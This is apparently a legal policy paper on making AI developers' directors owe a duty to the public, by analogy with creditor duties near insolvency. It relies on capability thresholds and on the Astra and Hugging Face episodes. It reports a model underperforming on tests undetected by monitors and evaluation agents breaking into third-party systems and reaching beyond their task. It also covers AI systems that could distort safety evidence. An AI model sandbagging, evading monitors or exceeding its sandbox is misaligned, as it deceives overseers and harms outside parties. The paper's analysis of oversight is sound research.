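A lawyer in the appeal, Mr Lee, argued for a simpler rule requiring directors to consider creditors at all times. The judges rejected it, partly because it would be nearly impossible to enforce. Directors of a solvent company can always say that they thought about creditors, and short of fraud it is hard to prove that they did not. When insolvency is close, a court can compare that claim with the company's finances and with what the directors did. A general duty to consider the public would be hard to enforce for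 the same reason. To test an AI company director's claim to have weighed the danger, a court would need independent evidence of how dangerous the system was at the time.

### Delaware's retreat

Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, has moved away from redirecting directors' duties near insolvency since Allen's 1991 opinion in *Credit Lyonnais*. Some creditors took his remarks about the "vicinity of insolvency" as grounds to sue.

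*Production Resources Group L.L.C. v. NCT Group, Inc*, by Glass, summarises a 2004 case brought by Production Resources Group, a creditor of the insolvent company NCT. NCT's charter protected directors from shareholders' claims that they had been careless, but Production Resources argued that this protection did not apply to claims by creditors. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine held that a claim for harm to the company still belonged to the company when a creditor brought it, so the charter still protected the directors. He read Allen's opinion mainly as giving directors a defence against shareholders' complaints when they had chosen a cautious strategy because they feared the company might not be able to pay its debts. He left open a narrow possibility that creditors could sometimes sue directors directly.

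In *North American Catholic v. Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors of a company that is insolvent or near insolvency cannot sue its directors directly for breach of fiduciary duty. The creditor in the case was a Catholic educational foundation that held licences to use parts of the radio spectrum. Clearwire, a start-up, had agreed to pay the foundation and its allies more than $24.3 million for their licences. The foundation said that Clearwire had about $29.2 million in cash at the time and was spending $2.1 million a month with no significant revenue. The market for spectrum then collapsed, and by October 2003 Clearwire had effectively gone out of business.

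The foundation sued three directors who worked for Goldman Sachs, Clearwire's main backer, and accused them of running the company for the bank's benefit. The court held that creditors cannot bring direct claims against directors for breach of fiduciary duty, whether the company is insolvent or close to it. Creditors have contracts, fraud law and bankruptcy law to protect them, and Delaware's judges had traditionally been reluctant to expand directors' duties.

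Creditors kept one type of claim, the derivative claim, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. They can bring it only if the company is actually insolvent. *Quadrant v. Vertin*, a long dispute about the company Athilon, showed that this right is of little use to them.

Athilon was insolvent, and its owner, EBF, held all its shares and some low-ranking debt, both worthless at the time. After the board adopted a riskier investment strategy, Quadrant, a senior creditor, objected that only the senior creditors would lose if the investments failed, while EBF would collect if they succeeded. This is the problem Jensen and Meckling described. According to Reed Smith (2014), the court rejected the complaint because directors owe no duty directly to creditors. They therefore had no conflicting duties to reconcile, and their job was to maximise the company's value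 for everyone with a claim on what was left. According to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Decision Clarifies Fiduciary Issues in Insolvent Company Context* (2015), the business judgment rule protects even a risky strategy if directors rationally intend it to increase the value of the whole firm. The court did let Quadrant pursue complaints about payments Athilon had made to EBF and its affiliates.

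In May 2015, the court rejected the directors' argument that a creditor should lose the right to sue if the company becomes solvent again during the case (Gibson Dunn, 2015). Quadrant still lost at trial that October. *Quadrant v. Vertin* (Epstein, Nahr and colleagues, 2015) explains that it was by then challenging deals Athilon had made with its owner after returning to solvency. Delaware creditors also still cannot sue directors for keeping a doomed company running and increasing its debt, a theory known as deepening insolvency, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Delaware Court Clarifies Creditor Derivative Standing and Directors Fiduciary Duties*.

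Delaware therefore no longer shifts directors' duties near insolvency as British law does. Actual insolvency changes who can bring a claim on the company's behalf, but directors have about as much freedom to gamble as before. Delaware judges are reluctant to add to directors' duties, so a duty to the public would probably have to come from the legislature.

### Weigh, minimise or stop

Germany leaves much less to directors' judgment. Under section 15a of its Insolvency Code, managers of an insolvent company must apply to open insolvency proceedings without undue delay. They have at most three weeks after the company becomes unable to pay its debts, or six weeks after it becomes over-indebted. A company is over-indebted when its debts exceed its assets and it is unlikely to survive the next twelve months. Managers who fail to file can go to prison.

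The British, Singaporean and German rules contain three kinds of duty. The first is a duty to weigh competing interests, which applies in Britain before liquidation becomes inevitable and in Singapore at the middle stage. The second is a duty to minimise loss by protecting creditors from further harm. British law on wrongful trading imposes this duty once a company has no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation. The third is a duty to stop, like Germany's, which leaves directors no choice. Australia's ban on insolvent trading is similar but milder, and penalises directors for letting a company take on debts it cannot pay.

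A hypothetical company shows how differently they work. It has £6 million in assets, owes £8 million and cannot pay this month's bills. It could close now and give creditors the £6 million. It could also take on a contract with an even chance of gaining £5 million or losing £3 million.

If the contract succeeds, the company will have £11 million, enough to pay creditors in full and leave £3 million for shareholders. If it fails, the company will have £3 million, all of which will go to creditors. On average, taking the contract raises the company's value from £6 million to £7 million but lowers what creditors receive from £6 million to £5.5 million.

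Directors who must weigh interests could probably take the contract. It makes the company more valuable, and an honest board might think a fair chance of full repayment is worth the £0.5 million that creditors lose on average. Directors who must minimise creditors' losses should refuse, though they could accept if the chance of success rose to 70%, because creditors could then expect £6.5 million. German managers would still have to file for insolvency on time, however good the contract looked. An insolvency administrator might then take the contract for the creditors' benefit, but shareholders and the managers they chose would no longer control the decision.

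For an AI developer, a duty to weigh interests would be the easiest to adopt and to satisfy, since directors in a race like Tan's could honestly weigh the public's interests and still carry on. A duty to minimise loss would require them to show that continuing was likely to leave the public safer than stopping. A duty to stop would remove the need to show this. However, Germany can make managers hand over a failing company because courts and administrators are ready to receive it, and AI developers have no equivalent institution to hand a dangerous system to.

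### The case against a creditor duty

Henry Hu and Jay Westbrook argued in *Abolition of the Corporate Duty to Creditors* (2007) that American courts should eliminate directors' duty to creditors because bankruptcy already protects creditors better. Once a company files for bankruptcy, it must disclose its finances, creditors gain a say in what happens, and a judge supervises the managers. They argued that a duty beginning at some uncertain point before bankruptcy provides none of these safeguards and leaves directors unsure whose interests to serve.

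The complaint about uncertainty is fair. Thirty-five years after *West Mercia*, British judges were still arguing over when the duty begins, and Phillips and colleagues consider the Supreme Court's "imminent" test vague. The confusion in Singapore's earlier cases also supports the complaint. Directors who cannot tell whether the duty has begun may become too cautious too soon, or ignore it.

The argument from bankruptcy is less convincing. Shareholders can take a great deal out of a company before anyone files for bankruptcy, as PetSmart's owners did. Creditors' other protections also depend heavily on contracts, which involuntary creditors do not have. The Singapore judges justified the duty on the ground that, near insolvency, creditors bear the risks of the business but generally do not control it. Bankruptcy eventually gives creditors some control, but directors may have lost the money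 on risky bets by then.

Hu and Westbrook's argument rests mainly on the existence of bankruptcy courts, and there is no equivalent for dangerous AI systems. This could mean that the public needs a directors' duty more than creditors do, or that governments should create an equivalent institution and leave directors' duties unchanged. Hu and Westbrook's reasoning favours the second conclusion, but creating an institution would take longer than changing directors' duties.

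### Who paid for the Fox River

AWA's directors approved the May 2009 dividend without considering its creditors' interests. This was not a breach, because their duty to consider them had not yet begun.

The main creditor was BAT, a large company with a contractual right to reimbursement. It was much better placed to protect itself than people living beside the river. BAT also relied on section 423 of Britain's Insolvency Act, which allows a court to undo a transaction at an undervalue if its purpose was to keep assets away from creditors, even if the company was solvent at the time. BAT won on that ground at trial, and Erskine Chambers' *BTI v Sequana* reports that the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2019. But Sequana had itself become insolvent, and according to Hailsham Chambers, Sequana repaid none of the dividend.

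The best time to protect the money was May 2009, before it left AWA. AWA already faced a real risk of insolvency, but the law did not require directors to consider creditors' interests until insolvency was imminent or an insolvent liquidation was more likely than not. Under a similar trigger, an AI developer's directors could believe that their next system had a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and still have no duty to consider the public.

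## When the duty would begin

If directors' duty to the public began only when a catastrophe was more likely than not, it would usually begin too late. Even selfish owners would normally have stopped before then, so the duty needs a different trigger.

### Why a probable catastrophe is too late

The owners of the hypothetical $400 billion developer would stop once the chance of disaster passed about 11%, while society would want them to stop at about 0.5%. If directors' duty to the public began at 50%, it would cover only risks that the owners would already refuse to take. Directors would have no such duty between about 0.5% and 11%, where the owners would continue and the public would want them to stop.

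Other numbers usually give the same result. Owners who can gain G by continuing, and who would lose a company worth W in a disaster, come out ahead on average as long as

(1 − p) × G > p × W

so they should stop once p, the chance of disaster, passes G ÷ (G + W). That limit is above 50% only if G is larger than W, which means that the project would more than double what the company is worth. Shareholders in a failing company are often in this position, so a duty that begins when failure is probable can still restrain them. A company already worth hundreds of billions of dollars would need an extraordinary project to be in the same position.

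If lawmakers chose a much lower figure, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe, neither directors nor courts could tell whether the directors' duty had begun, because honest experts might put the chance for the same model at 0.1% or at 5%.

A more workable rule would start the duty when a model will probably cross a capability threshold. Suppose directors think there is a 60% chance that their next model will cross a threshold for hacking ability, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance of catastrophe is 1.2%, which is more than society should accept, though the owners would accept a much higher chance. The duty would already apply, because the model will probably cross the threshold. The directors can argue about the 2% later, when they weigh the public's interests. To decide whether the duty applies, they need evidence only about the 60%, and tests can provide some.

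Somebody still has to judge how harmful an ability would be, but they can do it when they write the threshold, before any particular model or launch date depends on the answer.

### The thresholds that already exist

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twelve developers have published safety frameworks. Three of the most important are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Policies like these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

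| Threshold set in | What counts | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Executives, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | At "High", safeguards before release. At "Critical", safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Anthropic's policy | Help with biological and chemical weapons, scope for sabotage by AI systems, automated research | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Published risk reports and planned safeguards, with a promise to delay in limited circumstances |
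| Google DeepMind's framework | "Critical capability levels" | An internal governance body | A written safety case before broad release |
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, in tiers that each developer defines | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision | More safeguards, or no release, while the risk is unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, against thresholds that each large developer sets | The developer, though the attorney general can sue | The developer must publish its framework, follow it and report serious incidents |
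| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The developer, with a state office overseeing it | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |

OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be new, testable in advance, and either immediate or impossible to undo. A model is High for hacking if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

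Anthropic's original policy, as GovAI describes it, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current version makes no such unconditional promise, because Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and the company added a further tier, "tracked capability levels", in April 2026. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tier but criticizes the framework for still depending on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

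The laws mostly require developers to write their own thresholds and keep to them. California's definition of a catastrophe is much broader than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because it starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is the standard way to show compliance with the AI Act. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, negotiated with the governor, is closer to California's.

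A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May to track the threat better. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked abilities, though its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how it meets the California and EU rules, has a section on harmful manipulation. These changes may all have been sensible, but a struggling company cannot redefine insolvency. A legal duty for AI developers would likewise need thresholds that directors could not change, and a regulator would probably have to set and update them.

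### Accounts and capability tests

The laws also use training computation, a measure that works more like a balance sheet because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law covers models above 10²⁶. The EU also requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass its threshold. But computing power is a crude guide to what a model can do. Directors could use it to decide when to start testing, but not to determine whether they were near a dangerous ability.

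Accounts can be badly wrong too, as the estimate of AWA's clean-up costs was, but capability tests mostly err by underestimating a model, because they measure only what testers managed to get it to do. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. Anthropic's review of its policy's first year found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts or letting it reason step by step. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and it described its assessments as "more subjective than we would like".

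A model may also do badly on tests on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company told GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model at the time, to underperform in some tests, and the company's monitors failed to notice. Astra was following instructions, and it broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Still, insolvency law has never had to deal with this kind of measurement problem, because a company's stock does not shrink in response to an audit.

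Some thresholds can be confirmed only after a system has crossed them. Under one of OpenAI's two definitions, self-improvement becomes Critical when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and a board that waited for it would learn of the crossing months late. Anthropic's early policy tried to guarantee advance warning with a "scaling buffer", a sixfold margin between the model being tested and one that might be dangerous. Anthropic later admitted that it could not predict that margin confidently with its methods and had relied on rough predictions.

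Dangerous capability is also harder to reverse than insolvency. An insolvent company may recover, which is one reason British judges chose a late trigger. A developer can delete a model, but it still knows how to build another. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. Better safeguards can make a capable model less dangerous, but people may find ways around them.

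A duty that depended only on a model's capabilities would therefore never end. OpenAI's directors would have had it since the company's first Critical model in 2026, and within a few years it could be the normal duty of every leading developer's board. The law could avoid this by releasing directors once an outside body had confirmed that the safeguards worked, and restarting the duty as the next threshold approached.

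### Astra's four weeks

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new standard.

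OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. Agents taking one of its hacking evaluations had recently broken into a third party's systems, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident, after the AI platform of that name. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The company also promised to revise its safety framework, which in April 2025 it had expected to do before any model became Critical.

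OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer hosting it. The announcement also declared the safeguards good enough for release, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

If a duty to the public had begun with the formal finding, it would have bound OpenAI's directors for only two days before the release. If it had begun when the company could no longer rule out that the threshold had been crossed, it would have bound them for almost four weeks. The framework's halt at Critical would also have had no time to take effect after the formal finding, because OpenAI announced at the same time that the threshold had been crossed and that its safeguards were adequate.

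In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided outside evidence of how fast hacking ability was rising. The institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, had reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an attack on a simulated network of a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberate way in.

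GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at a cost of $429, and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168. The institute's chief executive had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

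Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test was easier than a real attack. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no security staff were watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. These problems make it hard to say what Astra would do to a real company. They matter less when comparing Sol with Astra, although Sol might have succeeded with more time.

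The jump looks less abrupt on a graded test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, and that neither model solved any of its "Elite" challenges. A board that had seen only Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have had no warning, but it would have seen from Irregular's figures that Sol was already succeeding on hard challenges about one time in six. To recognise an approaching threshold, directors need tests that show partial progress, with tasks hard enough that the current model still fails most of them.

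### Harm before release

The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, so a duty that began only when directors considered a release would have come too late. An evaluation of hacking ability can turn into a real break-in, whereas an audit can't make a company insolvent. When OpenAI later simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach systems outside its task in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

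Anthropic worries about a slower danger, that AI systems doing much of the work inside an AI company could influence how it trains their successors and distort the evidence about whether those successors are safe. In its policy, the company expects this risk to appear first within the major developers, before governments give such systems important work. Thieves could also steal an unreleased model.

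Existing rules deal with internal use mainly through reporting. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has analysed. Astra was released to the public less than 30 days after the first alarm. California's law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

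For the duty to reach these dangers, it would have to apply to decisions about training and internal use as well as release.

### Early triggers and false alarms

An earlier trigger catches more of the dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models cross a threshold. A strict alarm, which sounds only when tests show a probable crossing, might catch 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag 5 of the other 90. A cautious alarm, which sounds whenever testers can't rule out a crossing, might catch all 10 and wrongly flag 30. The cautious alarm catches the 2 dangerous models that the strict one misses, but it adds 25 false alarms, and three quarters of its alarms are false.

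Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each false alarm. If a missed crossing carries a 2% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, two missed crossings cost society $400 billion on average. If the duty prevented all of that harm, the cautious alarm would be worthwhile as long as each extra false alarm cost less than $16 billion. If it prevented only a tenth of the harm, the limit would be $1.6 billion.

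OpenAI reported that its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power being monitored. Delay also deprives the public of benefits, because a model that finds security flaws can help defenders fix them.

An early trigger could also make boards complacent, since directors who have responded to 30 false alarms may treat the next one as a formality. It is easier to justify if directors' duties are light at first, such as commissioning more tests and reading the results, and increase as the evidence becomes stronger.

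### A switch or a sliding scale

The law could impose the whole duty at one moment or let it grow. In the $400 billion example, the public would bear the $9.6 trillion of harm that the company could not pay for. If directors gave those losses a weight of w, from 0 for ignoring them to 1 for counting them in full, they should stop once the chance of disaster passed

50 ÷ (450 + 9,600w)

| Weight on the public's losses | Directors should stop above |
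|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.5% |

The first tenth of the weight produces about 70% of the effect on decisions. Even a weak duty could therefore change many decisions, as long as it began early and directors took it seriously. If the whole duty began only when a model was confirmed to have crossed the threshold, that early benefit would be lost, and a developer could avoid the duty by keeping its model just below the threshold.

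However, no court could tell whether a director had given the public's losses a weight of 0.1 or 0.4. Stages like Singapore's would be easier to enforce, because a judge can check what directors did at each one. As a system approached a threshold, directors would have to order suitable tests and review the results themselves. When a crossing became probable, they would have to weigh the public's interests before approving more training or wider internal use. A confirmed crossing could bring a stricter duty. OpenAI already makes a similar promise to start work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

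Lady Arden's warning about the sliding scale also applies to stages. If one model always fails a test and its successor always passes, the directors may have to go straight from ordering tests to meeting the strictest duty.

### What directors know and ought to know

If the duty required actual knowledge, it would begin when directors learned of a probable threshold crossing. That could be late at a company like Anthropic, where the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and then share the decision with the board. A test like the majority's in *Sequana*, which includes what directors ought to know, would also cover directors who could have found out by asking.

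Courts can apply that test to insolvency because companies have to keep accounts, and directors can reasonably be expected to read them. Published safety frameworks could serve a similar purpose. OpenAI's framework promises to test every covered model before deployment and to collect the results in a report. A director who never asked about that report would have trouble pleading ignorance of the results.

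The harder case is a director who reads the report and relies on it, although the tests missed a dangerous capability. If nothing else suggested danger, the duty would not have begun under that standard. That is fair to the director, but it leaves the public least protected from the models that are best at hiding what they can do.

The law could address part of this problem by presuming that a model has crossed a capability threshold once competent testers can no longer rule it out. Directors would then have to produce evidence that it hadn't. The presumption would also give developers less reason to avoid testing, since little can be ruled out about an untested model.

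Both leading developers have done something like this voluntarily. OpenAI tightened its controls in August while it was unsure about Astra. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway because it did not want to rely on that judgment alone. A presumption would make such steps mandatory, but it would also cause more false alarms.

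### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to building artificial general intelligence (systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. The Charter suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

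The clause is usefully drafted, even if OpenAI would no longer honour it. It avoids the need to judge whether harm is probable, because it depends on whether a project will probably reach a stated ability. It also gives two years' notice, far more than Astra's four weeks.

The weakness of the promise in OpenAI's Charter is that OpenAI would decide whether every condition had been met. The company would have to judge a competitor's values and secret progress, then conclude that it should give up its own business. The Charter also left the details to case-by-case agreements, so an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

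Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It also aims to follow its stricter industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other developers are doing so. Neither these commitments nor OpenAI's clause, which applies when a careful rival is ahead, would bind a company in a close race with a careless competitor, the race Tan describes. A statutory trigger could bind both companies in that race without either having to judge the other's progress or intentions first.

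## Who would be owed the duty and who could enforce it

A legal trigger would achieve little if nobody could sue directors who ignored it. When a British company fails, a liquidator can sue its directors for the benefit of its creditors. Nobody has an equivalent role on behalf of the public, although the attorneys general of Delaware and California now do something slightly similar in supervising OpenAI.

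### The duty to monitor

Directors of Delaware corporations already have a duty to watch for serious risks, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. According to Stanford Law School, directors can be liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting such risks to the board, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were failing to do their job and were not merely careless.

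In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a Caremark claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Food safety was the company's most important risk, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular way of hearing about the issue. Model safety looks just as central to an AI developer, but no court has yet applied *Marchand* to self-improving AI.

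The Delaware courts, however, dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers broke into its update system and used it to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including US federal agencies. The claim failed because the shareholders had not alleged specific facts that showed bad faith. As Stanford Law School reads the cases, such claims do better when directors have let a company break the law than when they have misjudged a business risk. California's SB 53 could therefore help shareholders, since an AI developer that departs from its published safety framework may now be breaking a statute.

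OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how hard it would be to prove bad faith. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, on 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a hacking evaluation but advised that nobody needed to stop it. The coalition says the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and that OpenAI patched the server and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, after which the agents attacked Hugging Face. These events look like warnings a board should not ignore. But a Caremark claim depends on what directors knew, and it isn't public whether they knew about any of this.

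Directors also owe the Caremark duty to the company rather than to the people it harms. Boeing's shareholders sued its directors after two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The victims' families had to bring their own claims against the company. If an AI developer's model harmed only people outside the company, and the developer never had to compensate them, shareholders suing on the developer's behalf would have almost no loss to recover.

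### Public benefit corporations

Delaware's public benefit corporation statute seems more promising. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anyone a dangerous model might injure would seem to count as materially affected.

The statute then greatly weakens the duty. The balancing requirement does not make directors owe anything to individual members of the public. Their decision stands if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound judgment would have approved it. Owning the company's shares does not usually count as a conflict.

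Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Not For Private Gain puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. If that is still about 26% of the shares, as it was in 2025, 2% would cost about $15 billion. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and since its listing anyone with $2 million of its shares meets the requirement. A charity could buy that many just to sue, although it would probably lose unless the board had done something outrageous.

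Latsonas says attorneys general oversee both public benefit corporations and nonprofits. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats them as regulators of nonprofits only. The statement's view fits the statute better for the balancing duty.

Even a well-placed plaintiff would struggle to enforce a duty to serve both shareholders and the public. Greg Curtis, who runs a nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that boards can avoid real scrutiny of their decisions by invoking several competing aims. A director can cite the public's interests to justify disappointing shareholders, or shareholders' interests to justify endangering the public. British law limits this problem by putting creditors first once liquidation is inevitable, but Delaware's balancing duty does not rank the interests it lists.

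### OpenAI's mission-only rule

For some decisions, OpenAI's directors do have to rank one interest above the others. In October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation in return for commitments from the company. According to the agreement published by the California Attorney General's Office (2025), the company's certificate of incorporation requires directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not the shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

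The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't join the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.

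In principle, this is stricter than any duty to balance. In the example of the $400 billion developer, directors bound by the rule would have to ignore the $50 billion shareholders stood to gain, and could continue only if the system was good for humanity after allowing for the risk. But the rule doesn't stop directors from making that judgment optimistically. A board that thought the system was worth $1.25 trillion to humanity could accept an 11% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which is as much risk as the shareholders would take.

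The foundation's finances can also give directors a reason to pursue profit. The foundation spends its wealth on charity, so a director might argue that a higher share price serves the mission. It will also receive extra shares if the company's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will make the foundation favour speed when caution would better serve the public.

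### Subject or danger

OpenAI's mission-only rule applies to decisions on certain subjects, whereas a duty shift would depend on how close the company's systems were to a capability threshold. Tying the duty to a subject avoids most of the problems with triggers. The rule bound OpenAI's directors throughout the four weeks the company spent working out whether Astra was Critical. It also binds them when they set the budget for safety research, years before any system approaches a threshold.

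The drawback is that someone has to decide which decisions are about safety. How the board divides a year's computing power between training a new model and testing the current one affects safety, but directors could easily describe it as a budget decision and go back to balancing competing interests. Hiring and the timing of a stock-market listing raise the same problem. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", and criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying.

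A duty that depended on danger would make this argument unnecessary, because near a threshold it would cover every board decision. The creditor duty works this way and applies to dividends and new contracts alike. A duty that depended on danger would also be easier to impose on every developer. Unlike OpenAI's investors, those of most other developers did not buy into a company with a charitable mission, and a rule that applied only once a developer's systems became dangerous would burden them less.

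The two designs could be combined. Directors could always be under a mission-only rule for safety decisions. When a model would probably cross a threshold, the rule could extend to all major decisions, and the board could be required to notify an outside enforcer. California's agreement does not specifically require OpenAI to report that a model is close to a threshold. It does require the foundation to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction in its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. OpenAI's senior executives must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission every year. When OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August, it told the federal government voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios'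 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Supervising OpenAI

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain argues that the attorney general of either Delaware or California could intervene if the foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if its safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. California can also take disputes about its agreement with OpenAI to court in San Francisco.

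The attorneys general supervise the company indirectly, by watching the foundation, which is supposed to watch the company. But the two boards share most of their members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, counts 11 directors at the foundation. Only Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, do not also sit on the company's board. The other nine are partly supervising themselves, which the agreement addresses mainly through annual training on the difference between their two roles.

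Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any year. Doing so against the foundation's wishes would be difficult because the foundation holds 26% of the shares, so its opponents would need about nine in ten of the rest. They would need the support of Microsoft, which held about 27% after the restructuring. The foundation's protection will weaken if OpenAI issues more shares and the foundation's percentage falls.

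The safety committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said there had been no pushback. Outsiders don't know which models it delayed or why. It is also unclear how closely the committee can follow the company's work, because its members are part-time and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them.

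### How states responded to the Hugging Face attack

After the Hugging Face attack, states acted against OpenAI by relying mainly on laws that apply to any business. Fifteen attorneys general, none from Delaware or California, signed a letter dated 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws and demanded that OpenAI stop the type of hacking evaluation that had led to the attack.

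California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. It names the foundation and the company as defendants, but no individual director. These claims are easier to use than the mission-only rule because the state does not have to prove what directors were thinking when they made a decision. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

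The fines could be very small. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000, though a court might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to hand over profits, would matter far more.

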